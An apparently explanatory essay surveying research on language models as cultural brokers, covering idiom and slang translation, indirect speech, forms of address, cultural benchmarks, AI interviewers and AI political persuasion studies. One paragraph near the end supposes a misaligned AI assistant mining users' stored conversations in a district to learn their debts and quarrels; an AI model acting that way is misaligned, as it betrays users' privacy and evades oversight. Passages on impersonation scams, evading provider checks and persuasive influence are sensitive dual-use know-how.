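Older models often got idioms wrong. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) checked 900 translations from nine systems, and the best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28% of cases. Newer models understand idioms much better. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. Native speakers wrote a sentence that used each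 idiom figuratively and, where possible, another that used the same words literally. The test also included short dialogues of both kinds, and the models chose the phrase's meaning from four options.

| Languages | GPT-5.2, figurative | GPT-5.2, literal | Gemini 2.5 Pro, figurative | Gemini 2.5 Pro, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Russian | 97.0% | 35.2% | 98.6% | 40.2% |
| Indonesian, Vietnamese, Emirati Arabic | 97.2% | 76.8% | 99.2% | 72.1% |
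| Twelve low-resource languages and dialects | 86.7% | 58.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% |

Both models recognised most idioms, even in low-resource languages such as Javanese and Yoruba. Their main mistake was reading literal phrases as idioms. An English equivalent would be reading that a cleaner kicked the bucket across the floor and concluding that the cleaner had died. The question may have encouraged this mistake by asking what the phrase "means", since a person might also give the idiomatic meaning after reading about a real bucket.

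Recognising an idiom is also easier than using one. Almheiri and colleagues had GPT-5 draft the dialogues for the test and native speakers correct them. In Emirati Arabic, Minangkabau (a language of Sumatra) and Yoruba, the drafts were so bad that the native speakers rewrote nearly all of them. Yet GPT-5.2, a later model, got 97% of the figurative questions right in the group that includes Emirati Arabic. Understanding matters more for most outsiders, who can avoid idioms in their own writing but can't stop other people from using them.

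Automatic scoring may be holding back the translation of idioms. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) pairs English sentences with a literal and an idiomatic translation in each of nine languages. Most of the 21 automatic metrics and language-model judges it compares, especially the older metrics and smaller models, scored the literal version higher. Using one of those scores as a training reward would teach a system to translate idioms literally.

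### Slang and jokes

New slang is harder to translate than old idioms because a model may have finished training before the slang appeared. *CULTURE-CMT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into English of 572 comments posted on Chinese social media in April and May 2026. One commenter wrote that "Ziwei" had no fighting spirit. Ziwei is a character in a well-known television drama, but the post was about a tennis tournament in Rome, and tennis fans use the name for the player Alexander Zverev.

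GPT-5.6 Terra's translations failed to convey the cultural meaning of 20.5% of the comments when the model was given the post and the comment being answered, and 29.2% when it was not. Claude Opus 5 failed on 22.9% in the better of its two modes. Comments that both used slang and depended on context were the hardest. GLM-5.2, one of the best models on the test, failed on 26.7% of these, compared with 17.9% of comments where the only difficulty was slang and 12.7% where it was context.

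Ordinary comments are easier to translate than the ones in this test, because Wu and colleagues started with 40,000 comments and kept ones that systems translated in clearly different ways. A language model also graded the translations, and its pass-or-fail decisions matched people's 77% of the time. The researchers, most of whom work for the social network Xiaohongshu, entered their own model, which came first with a failure rate of 17.7%. It beat GLM-5.2 by only about five comments, which is too small a lead to mean much. Its improvement over its own starting point is more useful to know. Training on 1.2 million social media examples cut its failure rate from 23.1% to 17.7%. An outsider with enough local messages could probably improve a small open model in the same way.

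Puns need a different approach, because the translator often has to discard the original words and write a new joke. *Pun Intended* (2026) describes a system built to do this. It translated "'That makes 144,' said Tom, grossly" (a gross is a dozen dozens) as *« Ça fait douze au carré », dit-il carrément*. The French means "'That makes twelve squared,' he said bluntly", and *carrément* ("bluntly") comes from the word for "square". Experts judged 88% of a sample of the system's French translations successful.

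General-purpose models did worse on jokes in marketing text. *Be My Cheese?* (2025) reports that they often translated idioms, puns and wordplay literally or awkwardly. The texts and languages were different, but instructions probably explain some of the gap. A system told that it is translating a joke can substitute another joke, while a model translating a whole email may not detect the pun.

### "Let's see, I'll try"

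Suppose a British company invites a supplier in Delhi to a meeting on Friday, and she answers *Dekhte hain, try karungi*. Word for word, this is "Let's see, I'll try". The company books a room, but she meant it as a polite no and doesn't come.

In Hindi, "I'll try" is a standard way to decline an invitation politely, according to Singh and colleagues, but their models predicted that the speaker would attend. The literal translation would probably score highly for accuracy. An English speaker can also say "I'll try" without much hope, but the company is likely to hear it as a tentative yes.

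Translating the answer as "No, I can't come" also has risks. It would make her sound blunt when she chose to be vague, perhaps to avoid embarrassing anybody, and she might really intend to try. A better translation keeps her words and adds a short note that they are often a polite refusal. A human broker could do the same and suggest asking whether another day would suit her. A language model can do this in a chat if the user allows notes, but a voice product that only translates cannot.

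Models do much better on indirect speech when a test gives them the possible meanings. On Hindi requests, offers and refusals, the five models in VakyArth picked the right interpretation from four options 90% to 100% of the time. They were right only 45% to 73% of the time when they had to decide whether a statement followed from what the speaker said, contradicted it or did neither. Each figure comes from only about ten items, but the multiple-choice average was higher for every model in every language. The second test is closer to real life, where listeners don't get a list of possible meanings.

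The models' mistakes also leaned predictably toward literal readings. On questions where one of the three wrong options was clearly literal, the models chose it in 59% of their wrong answers, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three. A user who knows this can ask whether a friendly answer might be a refusal, though a model that looks for hidden refusals will find some that aren't there.

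### Choosing a word for "you"

English speakers can say "I'll call you tomorrow" to anyone. In Vietnamese, the words for "I" and "you" depend on who is talking to whom. A young woman would say *Mai em gọi cho anh* to a slightly older man, calling herself "younger sibling" and him "older brother". She would say *Mai cháu gọi cho bà* to a woman her grandmother's age. Without information about the speakers, translation software may use *tôi* for "I" and *bạn* for "you", which is correct but would sound strangely distant from a niece.

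The English sentence does not contain the information about the two speakers that the translator needs, so even a better model would need someone to supply it. At WMT26, Zheng-Yu Huang and Richard Tzong-Han Tsai presented a paper, listed by Machine Translate in the conference programme, on evaluating English-Vietnamese translation with "dyadic profiles", or descriptions of the pair of speakers. A test with a single correct translation would not work here, because the best Vietnamese sentence changes with the profile.

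Family terms can also depend on religion. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) includes a question about what someone named Kabir in Bangladesh would call his mother's sister. Muslims there usually say *khala* and Hindus *mashi*. The question doesn't state Kabir's religion, so the model has to infer from his name that he is Muslim. A company can avoid the issue by addressing customers formally, but a criminal who writes to a woman posing as her nephew will give himself away immediately if he uses the wrong word.

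Hindi has different words for a father's younger brother (*chacha*), a father's elder brother (*tau*) and a mother's brother (*mama*). If someone requests a birthday greeting to "my uncle" without saying which one, a careful translator asks. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) proposes testing whether models also ask, offer several versions or just use the most common word. This is a better test of a broker's skill than asking what *tau* means.

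### Meaning, tone and social fit

*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) measured how well machine translation preserves more than a message's literal meaning. A language model wrote a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no requirements for each of 5,624 lines of film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. The requirements covered meaning, the speaker's purpose and tone, and social fit, such as the right level of respect. Ten systems translated the lines, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the translations.

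One Indonesian character tells a friend, Zhiya, that they cannot change the past. Google Translate produced an accurate Korean sentence with the formal ending *-seumnida*, which sounds like an announcement. The translation ranked in the top quarter on an ordinary translation metric but met only 2 of its 23 requirements, mainly because a comforting remark had become cold.

The average results for the ten systems fell from meaning to tone to social fit in every language:

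| Requirements about | Into Indonesian | Into Bengali | Into Korean | Into Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 84.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% | 69.9% |
| Purpose and tone | 75.1% | 71.7% | 66.8% | 56.8% |
| Social fit | 66.0% | 67.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |

These averages include some weak systems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro met 89.8% of all the requirements. It was also the judge, though there was no sign in other models' scores that it favoured itself. If anything, it was too strict: when native speakers checked a sample of its decisions, their answers implied that the overall scores should be 12 to 19 points higher in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, mostly for tone and social fit. Part of the decline in the table therefore comes from the judge's strictness, but the correction in Arabic was less than 2 points, so at least some of the decline is probably real.

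The native speakers saw only the translation and the checklist, because Haznitrama and Oh could not find enough people fluent in both languages of pairs such as Bengali and Korean. An outsider would have the same trouble hiring a broker for that pair, which is an argument for using machine translation.

### How researchers test cultural knowledge

Three well-known benchmarks take different approaches. For BLEnD (2024), Junho Myung and colleagues asked people in 16 countries and regions about everyday life, such as food, holidays and school. Five local people answered each question, and a model's short answer counts as correct if it matches one of theirs. For CulturalBench (2024), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues had people write difficult questions about 45 regions, and five others checked each question. INCLUDE (2024), by Angelika Romanou and colleagues, collects questions from local school,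 university and professional exams in 44 languages.

In BLEnD, GPT-4 scored 57 percentage points higher on its best culture than on its worst. In INCLUDE, GPT-4o answered about 77% of the questions correctly, and Alibaba reported about 80% for an open Qwen3 model in 2025. But INCLUDE uses exam questions, which test schooling more than social conduct, such as how to behave at a wedding, and some of them would have the same answer anywhere.

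The strongest models have probably closed much of the gap since 2024. Almheiri and colleagues tested a narrower kind of cultural knowledge by asking models for the meaning of idioms without any context. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.8% right in the high-resource languages and 92.5% in the low-resource ones, while Gemma 3, an open model, got 96.4% and 67.3%. A group that runs a small open model privately to avoid a provider's checks may therefore give up a lot of knowledge about less-documented cultures.

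Multiple-choice questions overstate models' cultural knowledge. BLEnD also has a multiple-choice version, with wrong options taken from other countries' answers. A model can answer a question about breakfast in Ethiopia by ruling out the Korean, Mexican and Greek dishes. CulturalBench has a harder version that splits each question into four true-or-false statements and gives credit only if the model judges all four correctly. Random guessing would succeed 1 time in 16. People scored about 92% on this version, and GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 61.5%. Models had particular trouble when several answers were right. For example, when asked which utensils Chinese people usually use, a model may identify chopsticks but miss spoons.

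Nor do these questions test whether a model would mention something without being asked. A company that wants its invitation translated for an evening in Ramadan needs someone to point out that the guests will be fasting until sunset, and it may not know enough to ask. (Knowledge that local people have never written down is a separate problem.)

### Asking in the local language

Asking in the local language can help, because people mostly write about Korean breakfasts in Korean, and a Korean question is more likely to draw on that text. But the model also has to understand and write Korean well. In BLEnD's 2024 tests, models did better in the local language for cultures with medium- or high-resource languages, such as Korea, and better in English for cultures with low-resource languages, such as Ethiopia.

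Bad translations of the questions could distort such comparisons. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) checked for this by having native speakers rate English translations of culture-specific questions, and found hardly any unacceptable ones for most languages. An outsider can easily ask in both languages, and if the answers differ, at least one of them needs checking.

### American defaults and national stereotypes

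Models that know local customs may still not follow them unless asked to. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models questions from international surveys of values, and by default the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Tarek Naous and colleagues (2024) tested models on Arabic text and found that they often preferred Western names, foods and drinks, even where the context called for Arab ones. The models' stories about characters with Arab names also dwelt on poverty and tradition.

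Telling the model whom it is writing for is the obvious remedy, but it doesn't always work. When Tao and colleagues told newer models to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's survey results for 71% to 81% of countries. For the rest, the instruction made no difference or moved the answers further away. Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that naming a country could also produce stereotypes, and that asking in another language did not reliably bring a model's opinions closer to those of that language's speakers.

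Advice based on a stereotype can be accurate on average and still be wrong for many readers. Suppose 70% of people in a country prefer formal letters. A model that always recommends a formal letter will be wrong for the other 30%. Telling it to write "for a Nigerian reader" does not help much, because Nigeria has more than 200 million people and hundreds of languages. "For a Hausa-speaking pharmacist in Kano who has bought from us before" would help more, but an outsider has to know the reader to write that instruction.

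### Adapting a message for its readers

Localization means adapting a message to a place, including its examples, humour, units and taboos. An American shop's email about a Labor Day sale is easy to translate into Spanish, but even a perfect translation can confuse Mexican customers, because Mexico celebrates Labour Day on 1 May and the American holiday is in September.

In the 2025 *Be My Cheese?* study, human revision improved the localization in every language tested. Evaluators changed words, adjusted the tone and replaced mistranslated idioms and cultural references, even where the grammar was fine. They struggled to decide when to keep an English term, which is partly a matter of taste. The study concluded that companies could not yet rely on leading models for this work without expert help, though models have improved since.

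A follow-up, *Be My Cheese?* (2026), recruited 75 native speakers in 15 places, including Egypt and Taiwan, to judge marketing emails full of idioms, puns and holidays. Each judge lived in the place the emails were written for, which matters because Spanish that works in Madrid may not work in Mexico City. Every prompt named the language and the country, so the study cannot show how much naming them helped.

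Haznitrama and Oh gave seven models about 1,090 difficult lines each, with four different prompts. When the prompt only asked for a translation, the translations met 36.4% of the requirements on average. Adding a description of the scene raised this to 40.3%, specifying the purpose, audience and tone raised it to 49.0%, and notes on how the two cultures differ raised it to 51.3%. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained the most, rising from 40.3% with the basic prompt to 64.1% with the purpose, audience and tone specified and 75.2% with the cultural notes.

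The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit. The bare instruction told the models to translate literally and not to adapt the tone, which few users would do. The model that wrote the checklists also had the same cultural notes, so translators who received those notes had in effect seen the marking criteria. *Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation* (Fong and Hayashi), a smaller study of Japanese and English dialogue, found that prompts about cultural norms gave limited and inconsistent improvements. Naming the audience is still worthwhile because it takes ten seconds, but a company launching an advertising campaign should also pay a few local people to read it.

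### Human brokers got cultures wrong too

Comparing models with an ideal broker would be unfair, because real brokers were fallible. The interpreters at Cajamarca came from the edge of the Inca empire, and one of them may have explained the Trinity as four gods. Brokers also described a society from their own place in it. A merchant's son from the capital might have had firm but mistaken ideas about farmers, and an outsider who relied on him would have taken them as facts about the country.

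The human scores on these tests do not show what one broker could do, either. The 92% on CulturalBench comes from people answering questions about places they know. No one person knows all 45 regions the test covers, and a Korean broker would probably do worse than GPT-4o on questions about Peru. Local people also disagree with each other. In Haznitrama and Oh's study, pairs of native speakers agreed on whether a translation met a requirement only 69% to 77% of the time in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean.

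But people have some idea of when they might be wrong. The same native speakers marked 8% to 17% of their answers as unsure, and in three of the four languages these answers agreed with the judge less often than their confident ones. A broker who says "I don't know how they do this in the north" gives the outsider useful information. Models can also express doubt, but the kinship example shows why they need to do so before choosing a word for "uncle".

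A second broker may also correct the first one's mistakes, whereas a second model may repeat them, as with the translation checks described earlier. But local people can learn to recognise a popular model's mistakes. A Vietnamese woman has good reason to phone her sister before sending money to a "nephew" who calls himself *tôi*, because a nephew would normally use a kinship term such as *cháu* with his aunt.

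## Local knowledge that is not written down

Tacit local knowledge is what people in a place act on but have not written down, and sometimes cannot put into words. A company can learn from books how Vietnamese nephews address their aunts, but not that one aunt stopped speaking to her brother last year over a loan.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about knowledge that is hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that people who can ride a bicycle usually cannot explain how they keep their balance. He later summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell". The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about everyday knowledge that people can state but a planner cannot collect in time. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that individuals have an advantage over any central planner because they know "the particular circumstances of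 time and place". A shipping agent could easily tell a planner which steamer is leaving half empty, but the ship would have sailed before the planner had collected all the other facts of this kind.

The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject of tacit knowledge by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, which required contact with people who had already built one. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he divides such knowledge into three kinds, which usually occur together.

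*Relational* tacit knowledge is merely left unsaid. People may keep it secret, or they may not realize that a stranger needs to be told, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". A model can learn it by asking, or by reading a local person's mention of it.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks science could explain it in principle. A model without a body cannot ride a motorbike up a mountain track, but its user can hire someone who can.

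*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people learn it by living in the group. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how much a loaf may vary requires knowing what the customers' society accepts. Collins does not expect anyone to turn such knowledge into explicit rules by small steps from what we know now.

Language models complicate this last claim. Speakers of a language cannot state most of its rules, yet models learned to use languages fluently from examples. A model may therefore be able to learn what a group cannot explain. But it needs a great many examples, and a district of 20,000 people may produce very few in writing.

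### One district

Suppose a foreign company wants to build a solar farm in a rural district and has to invite the landowners to a meeting. It needs to know who owes money to whom, because a farmer in debt may not be free to sign a lease. It also has to find the right official and a meeting place that everyone will enter, even though two of the families are feuding.

| Subject | In text | Learned by asking | Learned only by taking part |
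|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | Bank mortgages in the land register | The grain dealer has lent money to half the farmers | Whether an old loan between cousins still counts as a debt |
| Officials | The land officer's name and office hours | The deputy makes the decisions and sees people at a tea house on Thursdays | How long to chat with the deputy before raising business |
| The feud | A court file on a boundary dispute | One family owns the hotel, so the other will not go there | Whether the families have calmed down enough to share a room |

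The company can learn most of what it needs by asking, but the main obstacle is that local people may not think to mention what it needs to know. If the company asks whether the hotel is free on Tuesday, the answer will be yes. Nobody will add that half the landowners would stay away, because everybody in the district knows it. A human broker would probably mention it. A model can partly make up for this with better questions, such as who would refuse to come to the hotel. Its training data covers so many feuds that it can guess what might go wrong, even though the data includes nothing about the local feud.

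To learn the facts in the last column, such as whether the families have calmed down, the company can ask several people who are able to judge them, even if it can't do so itself. Each of these people would be doing a small part of a broker's job, perhaps without knowing what the company is planning. This works less well for the conversation with the deputy, because whoever is sitting in the tea house has to judge the moment without help.

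### How much models know from text

Models did badly in 2025 on facts like those in the first column, which should be the easy ones. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, using census data, local newspapers and local Reddit forums. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search did best on questions without numbers, scoring 56.8%. When the answer was a number, such as a county's median household income, models came within 2% of it at most 15.5% of the time.

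Web search had mixed effects. On the questions without numbers, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5% to 56.8% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 47.0% to 35.6%. (Gao and colleagues give Gemini's gain as 13.6 points, but in their own results that is the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without it.)

These models are now old, and census figures are on public websites, so a current model that can search for several minutes would probably find most of them. The test's more lasting limitation is that every answer came from an existing text, so even a perfect score would not show that a model knows unwritten things such as who owes whom. The United States is also unusually well documented, and a model would find far less about a village with no newspaper or online forum.

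### The Human Terrain System

The US Army tried to fill this gap by sending researchers to ask local people. From 2007, its Human Terrain System attached small teams, usually including one or two civilian social scientists, to combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan. Price (2017), in *Human Terrain at the Crossroads*, counts 31 teams and puts the cost at up to $800 million before the programme ended in 2014.

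Some Human Terrain teams learned things that soldiers had missed. *The Human Terrain System*, Sims's 2015 study for the US Army War College, describes a researcher who looked into the irrigation system in Paktika, in eastern Afghanistan. The war had killed the leaders who used to decide how people shared the water. Farmers had dug their own wells instead, which lowered the water table and made the old underground channels less useful. The military and the State Department had taken little interest in the channels before this research. In Iraq, women in one village told a researcher about local smuggling, which earned people about $10 a day to buy clothes.

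But most teams could work only through interpreters, with the problems described earlier. One Kurdish interpreter was so hostile to the Yazidis, a religious minority, that the researchers threw out the work they had done with him. In southern Afghanistan, teams often got clean-shaven young men from the north, some apparently no older than 18, who spoke little Pashto and had no standing with tribal elders. A woman interpreter in Iraq, however, made it possible to talk to people at home without a foreign man in the room.

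The work was also slow. An anthropologist in Khost calculated that one hour of interviews could take 10 to 12 hours of effort, partly because of the driving. The setting did not encourage honesty either. In Baghdad, a researcher interviewed people in their homes while Iraqi police searched for weapons and US soldiers watched.

Price cites four interview-based studies in which commanders said the Human Terrain Teams had helped them reduce violence and plan better. This is some evidence that the teams were useful, but the commanders could not easily tell whether the villagers had told the truth. Davies writes in *The Truth About Human Terrain Teams* that the army too often used the teams to compile basic village profiles, which one commander compared to "using a squirt gun to fight a forest fire". The software for storing and mapping the findings was cumbersome and did not connect to the army's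 main systems.

Better knowledge did not always change what the army did. In 2008 a team in eastern Baghdad concluded that the Sons of Iraq, local armed groups that the US relied on for security, would probably fail in one district. The US had already settled its strategy, and the warning did not change it.

### Asking a thousand people

An AI model would remove several of these obstacles. In a language it handles well, it needs no interpreter or armed convoy, and it can phone a thousand people in a morning. It could also compare what hundreds of residents say about the same debt, whereas Cortés depended on one woman to explain what was happening around him.

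Comparing many residents' answers can greatly improve accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that each resident has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and that their mistakes are independent. The majority answer among 25 residents would then be right about 98% of the time.

A state could also read people's messages, payment records and call records instead of asking them questions. People write things to their cousins that they would never tell a stranger. Payments show who lends to whom, and call records show whom people phone before they visit the deputy. Access to these records is the strongest reason to think that a model needs no broker to learn about a place. The argument is weaker for a company, which can lawfully use only some of its own customers' records, and for a criminal group, which would have to steal them.

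The interviewing software already exists. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes an AI interviewer that asked members of a representative US panel up to 123 questions by phone. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the company's model Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. They were all Claude users who chose to take part, and an average of about 500 per country is too few to learn much about any one district.

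There is less evidence on how AI interviewers compare with people. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text-chat interview with either a small open model or one of two trained but inexpert people. The students described times when they had needed help with their studies. In about the same time, the model asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers, and collected 65% more text. Students gave the human interviewers slightly more specific answers (3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.6), but the sample was too small to show whether that difference was real.

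Five of the 20 students whom the model interviewed skipped questions, 22 times in all, while nobody interviewed by a person skipped any. It may be easier to refuse a machine, which would be a serious weakness when the subject is a family feud. The chat format also kept the human interviewers from building rapport in person, so a fairer test might have favoured them. But the model had only 7 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own equipment, and much stronger models are available.

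A field study in rural India is closer to the invented district. Maurya (2026), in *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, tried six ways of asking 315 married women ten questions, including whether they used contraception and who would decide whether they had another child. Most of the women had no more than primary schooling. When a local volunteer read the questions from a paper form, the women answered 46% of the questions on average. An automated voice on the phone raised this to 74%. A more conversational version, with local dialect, respectful forms of address and murmurs of acknowledgement, raised it to 89%.

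Maurya did not assign the women to these methods at random or check whether their answers were true, and nobody told the women that the voice was a machine. Community health workers advised on the voice and the forms of address, and 21 volunteers each helped 15 women take part. In effect, Maurya relied on local brokers to set up a system that could then ask the questions without them.

Women may also have been more willing to discuss contraception with a machine than with a local volunteer. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of research on AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for subjects such as money and sexuality, on which people may adjust their answers to look good to a human interviewer. But it recommends them when complex follow-up questions are not essential, and an interviewer would find out about the hotel by following up. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software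 Engineering* (2026) similarly recommends AI interviewers for short, focused, low-risk interviews.

Simulated people cannot supply local knowledge that is not written down. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares five AI interviewers on 450 real participants and on simulated ones. Simulation is a sensible way to test an interviewer cheaply, but a simulated farmer cannot reveal a debt that nobody has written about.

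### Lies and outdated facts

As with the translation checks described earlier, comparing many answers helps much less when the errors are shared. Suppose a militia has told everyone to say that the feud is over, and only 40% of residents dare to tell the truth. An outsider who asks one resident and believes the answer will be right 40% of the time. Asking 25 residents and believing the majority makes the outsider more confident, but right only about 15% of the time.

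This kind of fear was common where the Human Terrain teams worked. Ryan Evans, a researcher in Helmand whose work Sims describes, concluded from more than 30 interviews that people's behaviour depended mainly on who they thought controlled the area. That very likely also affected what they told Evans.

A model can do more than go by the majority account. It can test the story with questions about where the families made peace and who was there, since people who have agreed on a short lie may contradict each other on the details. It can also check the story against payment records, or give more weight to residents who have nothing to gain. But working out who has something to gain takes local knowledge, which a good broker already has.

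Local knowledge also goes out of date. If 5% of the useful facts about a district change every week (another invented figure), only 60% of them still hold after ten weeks. War makes this worse. Sims writes that research from before a war is largely outdated once violence has forced people to move, and that in a very unstable area a team's findings are out of date by the time they are written up. A model's training data is usually months old, so it has the same problem. But as long as residents kept answering the phone, a system that called them every week, or read their messages every day, would be more up to date than any Human Terrain team.

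### Facts that people tell only to insiders

Foreign journalists can search the internet and translate almost anything on their phones, but they have also relied on *fixers*, local people who interpret, explain events and arrange interviews. The sociologist Noah Arjomand, who studied fixers in Turkey, argues in *Behind the Bylines* that their social networks, and the way they manage exchanges between reporters and sources, significantly shape the news. According to his book *Fixing Stories* (2022), an important part of the job is matching reporters with sources who want to talk to them, while police, militants, spies and nosy neighbours watch and pressure the fixer.

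A fixer therefore supplies access as well as information. Some sources would not give a stranger the same answers at any price, and they agree to talk because they know the fixer. The New Arab's *Fixing the news* notes that a fixer who vouches for a reporter risks losing those relationships if the reporter asks the wrong question. (Why people trust each other in this way is a separate subject.)

Fixers do not have to be born into the group they explain. *Local News "Fixers" and Humanitarian Journalism* describes a fixer who is not a refugee but has spent a lot of time helping foreign journalists report on refugees in Greece. Fixers can also lose their local knowledge. Arjomand (2022), in *Burcu, Elif, and Solmaz*, describes a "Producer's Paradox" in which local news workers who grow closer to their foreign colleagues gain influence over the story but lose some of their access to fresh local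 views. Brokers who learned by taking part need to keep taking part, which may be why an outsider cannot rely on notes from one interview with a good fixer.

People sometimes tell sensitive facts to outsiders. In Anthropic's interviews, a bereaved woman said she had confided in Claude because she had no friends or family to talk to. Some people will tell a machine things that they hide from their neighbours, because it does not gossip. They may be less willing to name a militia's informant, since the danger then comes from whoever might read the conversation.

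A misaligned AI that many people already used as an assistant could learn a lot without interviewing anyone. Users ask for help with a letter to a creditor, or paste in a brother's angry message and ask how to reply. If the AI could read the stored conversations of a few thousand people in one district, it might know more about their debts and quarrels than any single resident. A foreign company or a criminal group would usually lack this access and have to start by asking strangers.

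## Persuasion across languages

An outsider who knows a district well still has to persuade the people who live there. The manager of the invented solar company could write a pitch in English and have software translate it for the farmers, instead of using an interpreter. But without a broker who knew what to say, the manager would still have to choose the arguments and think of an answer if a farmer objected that the panels would ruin the grazing.

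The company could instead give a model the goal of getting leases signed and let it talk to each farmer in the local language, choosing its own arguments and answering objections. This is closer to what Malintzin did in Moctezuma's palace, where the Spanish officer made only a threat and she added advice and reassurance. Experiments on AI persuasion test this kind of direct advocacy, though nearly always in English.

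### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for a new tax. They ask 2,000 people to rate their agreement with the tax from 0 to 100, then randomly assign them to two groups. One group talks to a chatbot that argues for the tax, and the control group talks to a chatbot about something unrelated, such as cooking. Everyone then rates their agreement again. If the average is 58 in the first group and 50 in the control group, the chatbot's effect is 8 points.

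Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them probably comes from the conversation. A control group is needed because people often give a slightly different answer when asked a second time anyway. Researchers may also ask again weeks later, since a change of opinion that fades after the survey is of little use to an outsider.

An average does not show how many people changed their minds. An effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that 8% of people went from total opposition to total support.

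### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 adults in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with the control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after talking to an earlier version of GPT-4o, people had kept 36% to 42% of the original change.

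Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The final stages of training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Extra training for persuasion raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the weaker GPT-4o. A group that avoids commercial providers therefore loses less in persuasion than in knowledge of less-documented cultures.

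### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots on 2,306 people before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,530 before the 2025 Canadian election and 2,118 before the 2025 Polish presidential election. Each participant named their preferred candidate and the issue that mattered most to them, then had a short text conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates. The conversations with Polish participants were in Polish.

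The table shows how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate if their chatbot had argued for that candidate rather than for the rival.

| Country | Candidate | Difference, in percentage points | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
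| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These differences combine two effects, because one group heard arguments for the candidate and the other heard arguments against. A campaign that used a chatbot only to support its own candidate would gain less. In the American experiment, for example, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points among people whose chatbot supported her.

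People also rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ratings shifted by about 2.9 points in the United States, 10 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. About a third of the American effect remained after a month. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one point.

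The similar results in Canada and Poland are the best evidence so far that a model can argue about as well in another major language as in English. Both models used in Poland were foreign, one from OpenAI and the other from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the effect was three times as large in Canada as in the United States, probably because more Americans had firm opinions about the candidates. Differences like this between countries could easily hide an effect of language. A cleaner test would assign bilingual people at random to hear the same argument in one of their two languages.

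The American participants also had an unusual reason to listen, because the researchers told them that the AI was neutral and revealed only afterwards that it had instructions to persuade them. Voters would not listen as readily to a foreign government that openly wrote to them.

### Debaters and canvassers

Showing that a model can replace a good human advocate requires comparing the two directly, not just comparing the model with a control group. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether models or people were more persuasive overall. In English text chat, newer models are clearly more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy issues. The models moved opinions by about 14 points,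 compared with 4.7 for randomly recruited people, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. The debaters had helped to choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and stood to win up to £1,000.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still fell 4.1 points short of it. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

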